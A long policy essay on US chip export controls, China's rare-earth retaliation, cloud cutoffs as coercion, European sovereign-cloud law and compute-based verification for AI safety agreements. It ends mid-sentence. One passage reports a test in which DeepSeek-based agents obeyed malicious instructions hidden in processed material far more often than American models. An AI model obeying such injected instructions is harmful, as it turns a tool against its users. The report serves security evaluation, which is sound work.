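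American export controls helped create a competitor in Huawei. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) puts Huawei's expected chip revenue for 2026 at about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion. Huawei plans to sell its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei still trails Nvidia's best and has been exploring markets in Malaysia and Egypt.

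Few AI developers could recover as Huawei did. Huawei had large cash reserves, thousands of chip engineers, government grants and customers at home who bought its products out of patriotism as well as need, and it still took four years to regain its 2019 revenue. A lab in Paris that lost its cloud provider would have no product to sell within weeks, and it would still have salaries to pay.

### Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI

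The controls on Huawei are the kind of measure Pape calls a *strategic embargo*, which denies an adversary particular goods to delay its military progress. Counting them as a failed attempt at coercion is misleading, because Washington never asked Huawei for a concession that would have ended them. The success of a strategic embargo depends on how much the target can still make or do. The controls on AI chips that began in October 2022 are mostly of this type, so their success depends on how much they have limited China's compute and the capabilities of its models.

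US chip export controls have changed whose chips China buys. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 40 percent in 2025 and expected it to fall to 8 percent in 2026, with Huawei at about 50 percent. Beijing contributed to the fall by steering companies toward domestic chips, even after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

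Market share does not measure how much compute is available, however. Huawei can hold half the Chinese market and still leave Chinese developers short, and demand there still exceeded supply in June 2026. Smuggling also suggests a shortage, because buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers' prices if equivalent chips were readily available in China. Tencent's reaction to the November 2026 rule suggests that even large companies had no equal substitute for rented American chips.

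Developers have described the shortage too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. DeepSeek admitted in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading American ones because it was trained with less compute.

Yet the models have not fallen far behind. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. That seems a small gap for a country with perhaps a tenth of America's compute, but simple arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A lab with a fifth of its rival's compute,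 growing at the same rate, reaches the rival's present level after:

ln 5 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.65 years, or about 8 months

With a tenth of the compute, the delay is about 11 months. A large chip shortage therefore causes a fairly short delay as long as both sides keep growing quickly, and a Chinese lab can shorten it further by learning from published methods or distilling American models.

The calculation treats chips as the only difference between the two countries, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. China already trailed in 2022, and for much of the period it could still get American chips by buying versions that Nvidia designed to meet the rules, smuggling or renting. The evidence suggests that the controls had a moderate effect, delaying the best Chinese models by months. They probably had a larger effect on serving users, because a company can't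 make up for a shortage of chips by waiting for someone else's research.

How useful those months are depends on the government's purpose. Eight months may be very useful to a government that wants time to repair its own software before a rival can attack it. A government that wants lasting superiority will have to keep tightening the controls, as Washington has done almost every year since 2022.

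### Rare earths

China has meanwhile made it riskier for the United States to tighten its restrictions. China mines most of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and refines more than 90 percent of them. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began to require export licenses for seven of them, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of magnets.

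The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, partly through "is-informed" letters of the kind it later sent to Anthropic. It lifted those restrictions in early July after the two countries agreed on rare earth shipments. That month it also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said this was part of the deal on magnets, so China had been able to bargain over an American export control on AI chips.

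China went further in October 2025. Its new rules covered more metals, and also foreign products containing even traces of Chinese material, as Baskaran (2025) describes in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*. The United States had long applied its own chip controls to foreign goods in much the same way. After Trump and President Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China paused the new rules for a year. In turn, the United States suspended for a year a month-old rule that had extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

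China's suspension of its new rare earth controls has become a source of pressure. China announced on November 9, 2026 that the suspension would last only until January 10, 2027, while the two governments negotiate a longer deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China's April 2025 license requirement has stayed in force. That requirement covers dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for strong magnets in electric cars and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

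China has also matched specific American and European measures with its own. In June 2026, two weeks after Washington added names to its list of Chinese military companies, Beijing restricted exports to ten American firms. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* judged the step largely symbolic for magnets. In July the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia. The next day, China banned supplying 14 European organizations with goods that have military uses, and the ban also applies to foreigners who would pass on Chinese-made goods, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

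This record shows that retaliation can reverse some American controls, such as the software restrictions and the ownership rule. But the ban on selling China the best chips survived, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips appeared during the truce. China's restrictions have similar limits, since every shortage encourages other countries to open mines and refineries. Its *C* over rare earths should shrink much as America's does over chips.

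Very few targets can do this. Brazil and Malaysia have rare earth deposits but little of the refining that gives China its power.

### Where the record applies to the cloud

A cloud cutoff works much faster than most sanctions. A country that loses an import can usually run down its stocks while it looks for other sellers, as Huawei did in 2020, but rented computing cannot be stored. A developer that loses its servers has to decide within days whether to comply, before any of the 15 percent reductions can help it, so *C* is highest when the demand arrives. In the Threat and Imposition data, half the cases with a known end were over within a year and three-quarters within 2.7 years, which is less than the three years the target in the worked example needed to escape.

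Because there are so few cloud providers, a cutoff is also easier to enforce than a ban on oil sales, which requires officials to find ships and middlemen all over the world.

When providers do more than the law clearly requires, as Microsoft did with Nayara, they raise *C* without any effort by the government, but the government also loses some control. After the 2015 agreement, many large European banks still refused to deal with Iran for fear of American penalties, and Iran complained that it was not getting what it had bargained for. A cloud company that has dropped a risky customer may be just as slow to take it back. If so, the home government cannot deliver the relief it promised, which again raises *q*.

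Other features of AI make a cutoff less effective than excluding a bank. A developer that can find enough chips can change providers without waiting for others to do the same, and any chips it owns keep working after an embargo begins.

Open-weight models reduce *C* further for businesses that only use AI. A hospital that has downloaded such a model can run it on modest local hardware, and no order to an American company can make it stop. The downloaded model may be somewhat worse than one in the cloud, which matters more for designing drugs than for summarizing patient notes. Open-weight models are less helpful to a lab that wants to train a leading model, because it still needs thousands of chips. The threat of a cutoff is therefore much stronger against the few organizations building advanced models than against the many that use them.

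Those few organizations usually cannot grant what a government wants. If Washington threatened Europe's AI labs to make the EU relax its digital rules, the labs would bear *C* while the EU decided whether to give up *V*. The loss of one startup might matter far less to European officials than to the startup. Pressure on a developer works better when the developer itself can comply, for example by accepting safety tests or dropping a military customer.

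The sender's losses are harder to judge. A review quoted by Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, finds that sanctions do large and often lasting damage to targets, while the effects on senders are small and short-lived. That finding is about whole economies, and a few companies can still lose a great deal. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 when Washington briefly stopped sales of its H20 chip, and that figure does not include the market it has since lost to Huawei.

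While compute is scarce, a cloud company loses less than a chip maker when it is ordered to cut off a foreign customer, because it can rent the same chips to someone else. A general loss of trust would cost more. If foreign customers feared being cut off next, they would move work that no order had affected, and American providers would find it harder to fill that capacity once the chip shortage ended.

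## How targets reduce their exposure

A foreign developer can prepare for pressure from its cloud provider's home government. Some preparations keep the government from reading the developer's data, and others let the developer keep working if its cloud access is cut off, but few do both. As in the bargaining model, anything that makes a cutoff easier to survive also weakens the threat of one.

### Keeping data at home

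The simplest precaution is to have the provider store all the customer's data in the customer's own country. American hyperscalers offer this across much of Europe, often at little extra cost. Local storage gives that country's courts and regulators power over the data center and reduces the traffic that crosses foreign cables, which an intelligence agency might tap.

Renting servers in the developer's own country does not change who can give an American provider orders under the Cloud Act or American sanctions law. A developer in Lyon with an American provider could lose access to a server in Lyon as quickly as to one in Virginia.

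In the explanation attached to its proposed regulation, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Commission writes that storing data locally met only some of the public sector's needs. It adds that enforcing data protection law led to tighter contracts but did little to reduce dependence on foreign providers.

### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

A *sovereign cloud* is a service designed so that no foreign government can read its data or switch it off. Companies apply the label to services that offer very different levels of protection.

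American providers sell separate European versions of their clouds. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, run by a European subsidiary with staff who live in the EU. Microsoft has relied more on promises, which the commentary *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin and Edelman, 2026) describes. The company promised to fight any order to suspend its European cloud, and wrote that into contracts with European governments and the Commission. If it lost in court, European partners could keep the service running, and Microsoft stores backup copies of its code in Switzerland.

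Microsoft's promises to fight orders to suspend its European cloud services in court and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland are more useful to a ministry than to an AI lab, which has no contract containing them. A lawsuit could also take longer than a lab can wait, and the Swiss copies would help only if Microsoft's partners had engineers who understood the code.

In the second arrangement, a local company runs American software under license. S3NS, which the French defense company Thales controls, operates Google's cloud technology in France. Orange and Capgemini founded Bleu to do the same with Microsoft's. If the operator keeps Google out of its data centers, Google has no customer files to hand over. But the US government could forbid Google from sending updates. The installed software would keep working, but it would accumulate security flaws that the operator might be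 unable to fix.

Wholly local providers such as OVHcloud and Scaleway in France run their own software, much of it open source. A foreign government can still impose legal demands on them if they do business in its territory. In 2024, Canadian police obtained an order requiring OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to produce account records from servers in France, Britain and Australia. An Ontario judge upheld the order in 2025.

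| | American provider's European service | Local operator using American software | Local provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the keys to stored data | The customer or the American provider | The customer or the local operator | The customer or the local provider |
| Who employs the staff | A subsidiary of the American company | The local operator | The local provider |
| What happens if American updates stop | The subsidiary needs the code and people who can maintain it | The service runs for a while and grows less secure | Most of the service is unaffected, but software for the chips goes out of date |
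| Main weakness | An order to the parent company | An order to stop supplying software | Fewer advanced chips and fewer ready-made services |

All of them run AI mainly on Nvidia's chips. The November 2026 rule on rented chips does not apply to European customers, but the US government could use the same method on a provider in Paris.

### How the Commission rates its own suppliers

The EU began by changing what its own institutions buy. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which the Commission published in October 2025, scores providers on 48 criteria covering legal control, data, operations and supply chains.

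In April 2026 the Commission used the framework to award four contracts worth up to €180 million in total. A group led by the Belgian telecommunications company Proximus won one of them with services from S3NS. The other three winners used European technology and received a higher rating, according to Lascano Tribin. The Commission was willing to buy American software from a European operator, but considered this less independent than using European technology.

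### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On June 3, 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the Commission proposed to extend this approach to every public body in the EU. The act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* and Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) summarize their main requirements:

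| Level | Main requirement | Who examines the service first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and data located in the EU | The provider itself |
| 2 | Proof of independence from governments outside the EU, and openness about the software supply chain | An independent auditor |
| 3 | Ownership and control from within the EU, with conditions on staff | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU | An independent auditor |

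A provider at levels 2 to 4 would pay for the audit and have it reviewed every year. A national authority would then decide whether to recognize the service, and authorities in other member states would have 60 days to object.

The rules would bind EU institutions and public bodies when they buy cloud services for their own use. Every buyer would need a service of at least level 1. Member states would have to identify public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defense, policing, energy and health, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. A body on an unsuitable service would have up to 12 months to move. Buyers could ignore the levels if no recognized service met their needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would cost far too much.

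Private companies could ignore the levels, although the Commission could later require assessments and protective measures from some in critical sectors. A draft report in the European Parliament would make sovereignty requirements mandatory for private critical operators. Connect Europe, which represents large telecommunications companies, has urged caution about that, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. An AI lab would be unlikely to count as a critical operator under either version.

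Accounts differ on how much the act would change. Tech Times reported that no American provider could legally meet the standards for the most sensitive work. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso, argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposal would mostly preserve the present market. About 70 percent of public activity would stay at level 1, which American companies already meet with their European data centers. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign clouds" that involve American hyperscalers, and no level examines dependence on foreign hardware. Both accounts can be right, because the sensitive work is a small part of what governments buy.

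Level 3 also has an exception. The Commission could let providers from an "associated third country" qualify if that country has, among other things, no means of forcing a provider to disrupt its service or enforce foreign sanctions. The United States has such means, so it should not qualify under the current text. But the Commission would make the decision, and Irion warns that a body with so much power over the scheme would be exposed to geopolitical pressure. A request for this status might well come up in future trade negotiations.

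The act also has a gap that matters more for AI than for ordinary computing. Its definition of a cloud service includes remote access to an AI system but excludes the system itself and the model behind it. A ministry could therefore buy access to an American model through a fully recognized European cloud. If the US government repeated its June order, the developer would have to withdraw the model regardless of the cloud's sovereignty rating.

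In early December 2026, the proposal still needed approval from both the Parliament and the member states' governments. Members of the Parliament argued in November that the proposal should give Europe more control and help European technology companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). European Parliament Research's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on November 18, notes that several European groups support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

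Even if the act were approved quickly and entered into force on January 1, 2028, member states would have until January 2029 to assess their risks. A ministry that then had to change providers could take until about January 2030 to do so.

The act would also try to expand Europe's data center capacity, with faster permits and a goal of tripling capacity in five to seven years. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, wants the money for this to be "secured rather than assumed". Without more European capacity, buyers could come to rely routinely on the exceptions for unavailable and overpriced services.

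### Open-weight models as insurance

An organization that uses AI but does not develop it can protect itself from both surveillance and being cut off by running a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, because the model's developer cannot see what anyone asks that copy.

The cost depends on the size of the model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up:

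10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them can hold the model and still have enough memory to run it. Such a server costs roughly $300,000. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop graphics card.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A European hospital can run its own copy of one without giving Beijing any power to stop it. However, Chinese developers could stop publishing new versions, and the hospital's copy would then fall behind. The model's training may also affect its answers, for example by making it avoid topics that Chinese censors dislike.

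Security is another concern. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. The center is part of a government that wants the world to buy American AI, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test. This is an advantage of open-weight models over those available only through a company's servers.

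A lab that builds its own models gets less protection this way, though it could adapt an open-weight model on a modest number of chips and keep selling a product.

### Renting from both powers

A developer could also rent from an American and a Chinese provider at once. If each government had a 5 percent chance of cutting it off in a given year, and the two decisions were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be:

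0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

Splitting work between clouds in two countries increases the risk of surveillance, since officials in both could obtain records about the developer. Engineers must also keep the software working on both clouds, and any work that only one cloud can do is still at risk. Chinese providers have too few advanced chips to take over a large training run.

A contract with a Chinese provider also attracts attention. A lab in Jakarta might see it as a backup, while American officials see it as a reason to refuse chips to the company that runs the lab's data center. The State Department's August 2026 draft letter, which demands that partner countries choose, suggests that Washington may not tolerate such arrangements indefinitely. They suit ordinary business software better than AI.

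### Owning chips and sharing them

A developer that runs its own chips in its own building does not depend on a cloud company, and the chips keep working if the US government stops the developer from buying more. Remote controls built into the chips would remove much of this protection.

The main drawback of owning chips is price. If each H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the servers, network and building, the 16,384 chips that the Paris developer rented for 90 days would cost about $655 million to buy, against $71 million to rent. At $2 an hour per chip, a full year's rent for the cluster is $287 million, so buying pays off after a little over two years of constant use, before counting electricity. A developer that trained for only 90 days a year would need about nine years, and by then the chips would be obsolete.

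Countries can spread this cost by buying together. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU founded in 2018, has more than 30 member countries, including Britain, Norway and Turkey. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. European AI companies can apply for time on EuroHPC's computers, but they must share them with climate scientists and physicists, and cannot rely on getting thousands of chips at a day's notice.

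The proposed act would create a "EuroCloud Federation", through which public bodies could lend one another spare computing capacity at cost. The European Commission expects membership to cost about €75,000 a year at first and perhaps €30,000 once most eligible bodies have joined. The federation would help a city government whose provider had stopped serving it, but private labs could not join.

Sharing chips also has a physical limit. Ten countries with 2,000 chips each can run ten medium-sized projects, but they cannot easily train one large model because the chips are too far apart. If they put all 20,000 in one place to train it, the other nine would depend on the host country, which could favor its own labs in a crisis. Depending on an ally may still be safer than depending on the cloud providers' government, and the partners could agree in advance on rules for shortages.

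### Losing the cloud overnight

Suppose the Paris developer is halfway through its 90-day run when the US Treasury sanctions it, and its American provider closes the account that evening. The remaining 45 days of training amount to:

16,384 chips × 45 days = 737,280 chip-days

A lab that keeps everything with one provider loses its half-trained model if it is cut off, and can then only go to court. It can easily avoid this by copying the unfinished model to another company's disks every night. Each copy might take up 5 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over an hour. The lab would then lose at most a day of training, worth about $790,000 in rent.

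The lab still needs somewhere to run the copy. It could sign a standby contract with a French provider for 1,000 chips, assumed to be enough to serve its existing customers. At $2 per chip per hour, the contract would cost $17.5 million a year. Another option is to buy 2,048 chips for about $82 million and use 1,000 of them for customers and the rest for training. These figures are illustrative.

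| Time since the cutoff | Standby contract for 1,000 chips | 2,048 chips of its own |
|---|---|---|
| A day | Customers still have service, and training has stopped | Customers still have service, and training continues at about 6 percent of its old speed |
| A month | The lab rents 4,096 more chips, if the provider has them, and resumes training | The lab has done 4 percent of the remaining training |
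| A year | The lab finished its model about five months ago | The lab has done about half of the remaining training |

The standby contract gives the better result only if the French provider can find 4,096 more chips. If it can't, the lab will still have its old product after a year, but no successor. The lab with its own chips depends less on luck, but it would probably abandon the run after a few weeks and use its 1,048 spare chips to adapt an open-weight model, because a rival that kept its cloud access would have released something better long before the original run ended.

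The French provider might also refuse to help. American sanctions orders commonly let the Treasury sanction foreigners who give material support to someone on the sanctions list, and a provider that needs Nvidia's chips and dollar payments could lose both. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, but it applies only to the laws it lists, mainly on Cuba and Iran. A lab planning for this case should ask its standby provider beforehand what it would do.

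### The American objection

American critics say that Europe is protecting itself against its friends. *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American business, argues that a company's nationality alone should not exclude it from European contracts. Heiber notes that the US government buys sensitive equipment from European companies. Italy's Leonardo, through its subsidiary Leonardo DRS, makes key components for American ballistic missile submarines, and France's Thales supplies parts of American passports.

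Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has warned of a "digital sovereignty trap". The phrase fits a common American argument that countries that insist on building their own technology spend a lot and end up with something worse. Europe's shortage of chips lends this argument some support. A ministry that moved its AI work to a weaker provider would have worse service every day to guard against a cutoff that might never happen.

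The European Commission is concerned about the laws that bind American companies, whatever the companies intend. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch." On this view, a company's nationality matters because it determines which government can give the company an order. Virkkunen acknowledged that American providers would struggle to reach some of the highest levels because of their legal obligations at home.

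Heiber's best example also supports the European side. The Pentagon requires foreign-owned contractors that handle classified work to have arrangements limiting the parent company's influence. Leonardo DRS has operated under one that gives American citizens with security clearances control over sensitive matters. Europe's level 3 rule is stricter because it generally excludes foreign ownership, but having S3NS run Google's software follows much the same principle.

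European industry is less united than the Commission's language suggests. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, welcomes the proposal in its position paper *Cloud AI Development Act* but asks for openness to trusted partners, as long as that does not dilute the levels.

### Whether customers are moving

Spending figures do not yet show customers leaving American clouds. The European Commission estimates that EU providers' share of the European market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since. Three foreign hyperscalers hold more than 70 percent of that market. The €180 million in sovereign contracts that the Commission awarded in April is about 0.1 percent of global spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

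Market share responds slowly, because large customers sign multi-year contracts and take many months to move. Any decisions made after the June shutdown would barely show in the figures yet.

Some public bodies have switched away from American office software, which is far easier to replace than a training cluster. The International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor lost his Microsoft account, decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved its officials' email off Microsoft's systems that year. On June 4, 2026, the European Parliament replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant as the default on its computers, according to Tech Times.

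Companies have been more hesitant. Airbus said in late 2025 that it would seek bids to move some of its most important business systems to a European cloud, but its digital chief was not certain that any European provider was big enough. Surveys also measure attitudes better than purchases. Lascano Tribin cites a poll by his employer, the communications firm Edelman, in which 63 percent of Germans trusted companies headquartered in Germany and 34 percent trusted foreign ones, but many of these people presumably work for firms that rely on Microsoft.

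Among AI developers, the French company Mistral has taken the clearest step toward independence by deciding to operate its own computing. In June 2025 it announced a data center south of Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, partly to rent to other European companies. For this computing, Mistral doesn't need an American cloud provider, but it still needs American chips.

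## What this means for international cooperation on AI safety

A lab that runs its own chips, as Mistral plans to, is harder for Washington to cut off. It also would not be covered by any system in which American cloud companies report large training runs. Those reports would help if countries ever agreed to limit dangerous AI work, because each would want to check that the others were complying. This checking, called *verification*, is easier when a few companies own most of the machines, but it also requires states to trust the governments that can give those companies orders.

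### The case that concentration helps

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that hardware is the part of AI that governments can most easily control. People can copy training methods and datasets without leaving a trace. The chips for a large training run fill a building, use as much electricity as a town and come from a handful of factories, so officials can find, count and withhold them.

Because ownership of AI compute is concentrated, inspectors would have fewer companies to check under an international agreement. An agreement that bound Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the large Chinese owners would cover about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Inspectors would need many more arrangements if the same chips were spread across a thousand firms.

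Heim and colleagues, who studied cloud companies as intermediaries, proposed that providers protect customers' models from theft, keep records, check what customers report and sometimes enforce the rules. Common rules would also make refusals more effective. Suppose a customer wants to train a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses, and the provider is suspicious. If only that provider refuses, it loses the sale and the customer goes to a competitor, but if every large provider applies the same rule, the customer has almost nowhere else to train the model.

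A pause in AI development is harder to enforce because every lab is tempted to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose a lab values the outcome at 4 if it races ahead alone, 3 if it and its rival both slow down, 2 if both race and 1 if only the rival races. Racing gains the lab one point whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down.

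Now suppose the labs' cloud companies look for secret training runs and withdraw the chips of any lab they catch, so that the lab loses 5 points. If they catch a secret run with probability *d*, a lab that races loses 5 × *d* points on average. Slowing down is better for the lab when that loss exceeds the one point it would gain by racing, so *d* only has to be above 0.2. The real value of *d* would probably be much higher, because a large run is hard to hide from the company that bills for it.

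### The case that coercion drives states away

A system that lets its owner monitor every large training run and stop any of them would also be a powerful means of coercion. States that expect the owner to misuse it will avoid it. Suppose developers do 100 large runs a year and American providers host 80 of them. If the US government uses this position to win trade concessions, and 20 of the 80 move to national data centers or Chinese clouds, American providers can report only 60. The developers that leave will tend to be those with the most to hide, such as firms that work for their own country's military.

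Governments can also use inspections to spy. To confirm that a lab kept to a limit, an inspector might want its power records, its code and copies of its model, and a spy would want the same things. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the eavesdropping equipment of United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons.

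The inspectors had already left Iraq a few weeks earlier, just before American and British air strikes. The Security Council replaced the inspection body that December, and the new one employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials see AI safety talks with China as a way to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese negotiators who know this have a reason to share less in the talks.

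Safety reasons look like pretexts when a government combines them with other demands, as Washington did when it asked the Emirates for both security safeguards and investment in American data centers. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Pakistan warned at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". She took the remark as a criticism of American chip controls.

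Sastry and colleagues warned that careless controls on compute could invade privacy, harm economies and put too much power in a few hands. They recommended exempting small users and adding safeguards against abuse.

The two arguments differ mainly on how easily states can leave American clouds. Most cannot leave soon, since European customers still rely on those clouds and few other providers have enough advanced chips. That favors using the concentration while it lasts. But China already runs most of its compute at home, and its cooperation matters more to an agreement on advanced AI than that of any country except the United States.

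### When a state would join

A state that is thinking of joining a shared system of checks can compare the safety it gains with what it might lose. Let *S* be the safety benefit of joining, *q* the chance that someone abuses the access the state grants, and *L* the state's loss if that happens. The state should join when:

*S* > *q* × *L*

With *S* = 10 and *L* = 100, the state joins only if *q*, the chance of abuse over the whole life of the agreement, is below 0.1. A 1 percent chance of abuse each year adds up to just under 10 percent over ten years, so the state would join, but only just. At 3 percent a year, the total is about 26 percent and the state stays out.

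*S* is also smaller than it first appears, because it should count only the extra safety a state gets from its own membership. If other countries stop dangerous training runs, states that did not sign are safer too. If a state would get 7 of the 10 points without joining, *S* is 3, and the state joins only if *q* is below 0.03. Members could raise the benefit of joining by sharing some things only with one another, such as early warnings or access to advanced models.

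Some countries would give up more secrecy than others by joining an inspection agreement. American authorities can already subpoena the usage records of a French lab that rents from an American provider, so the lab would give up little more by showing those records to inspectors. Inspectors in a Chinese data center would see much that American officials cannot see today. States whose training runs are already visible would therefore lose least by joining.

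*L* also has two parts, because an abuser could use its access to spy on the state or to cut it off. Suppose the state would lose 40 from spying and 60 from a cutoff. If each has a 0.1 chance, the expected loss is 4 + 6 = 10, which equals *S*. A reform that prevents spying but not cutoffs would reduce the expected loss to 6.

### How people reacted to the June order

The June 12, 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models partly tests both arguments. Users around the world lost access within hours, faster than any treaty body could have acted. If the models had been as dangerous as officials feared, that speed would have been valuable.

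Many of the complaints were about how Washington made the decision. Chatham House said the government's approach undercut global safety and governance. Just Security said the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by saying publicly what threat it was addressing, what steps would remove it, and how likely other companies' models were to have the same weakness.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai considers how much the American measures exposed a gap between AI companies' safety claims and their interests. Chinese readers who believe the measures exposed such a gap will discount the next American warning about a dangerous model, even if it is true.

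According to Reiners, the European Union and Canada have looked for ways to strengthen their joint bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI. But no ally is known to have left a safety forum over the order, and within days G7 governments were discussing how to get access to the models. So far the order has made allies want guarantees more than it has made them withdraw. It did not require any state to open its own laboratories, so allies' reactions to it are little evidence of whether states would accept inspection.

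### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have kept talking about AI while restricting each other's trade. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

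After the U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call AI "super intelligence".

In November, Bessent said the next round of talks would cover sharing methods for testing models and setting up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

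Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The Xinhua article does not mention a military agreement.

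The American rule on rented chips took effect the same day. China stayed in the talks despite this pressure, but neither side had to trust the other much. Each decides what to report through an incident channel, and nobody inspects a military command to check whether a human made a decision. *L* is close to zero, so even a very suspicious government can take part. A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each country would want to look inside the other's data centers.

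Both governments also link AI safety to their competition over compute. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests in September. Bessent told CNBC that an American technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip disputes remained unresolved after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

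### The safety institutes, the G7 and the United Nations

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Its members, which do not include China, compare testing methods and have run joint exercises. In late 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation."

The network has no right to see any company's models, so each institute depends on developers and the developers' home governments for access. Britain's institute ran into this problem when the US government briefly asked American companies to withhold new models from it.

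The G7 has made little more progress. Its June summit ended without an agreement on access for "trusted partners", and Reiners writes that American controls on advanced models have only tightened since.

At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

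In July, China launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as an offer to share AI with developing countries so that a few American companies don't dominate the technology. Two groups of countries could end up with different ideas of what a safe model is, and neither group could check the other's training runs.

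### Triggers, appeals and guarantees

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of concentrated compute while making it harder to abuse. A state that puts *q* at 0.2 and *L* at 100 expects to lose 20 by joining, twice the safety benefit of 10, so a reform has to lower *q* or *L* to make joining worthwhile.

A government could publish narrow conditions under which it will cut off cloud access. Officials could still break the rules, but other states would notice, so officials would have more to lose by abusing this power and *q* would fall. Compute thresholds already work this way, since a developer can estimate before starting a training run whether it will pass 10²⁵ operations.

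It is harder to define when a finished model is dangerous. Anthropic said after the June order that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four points:

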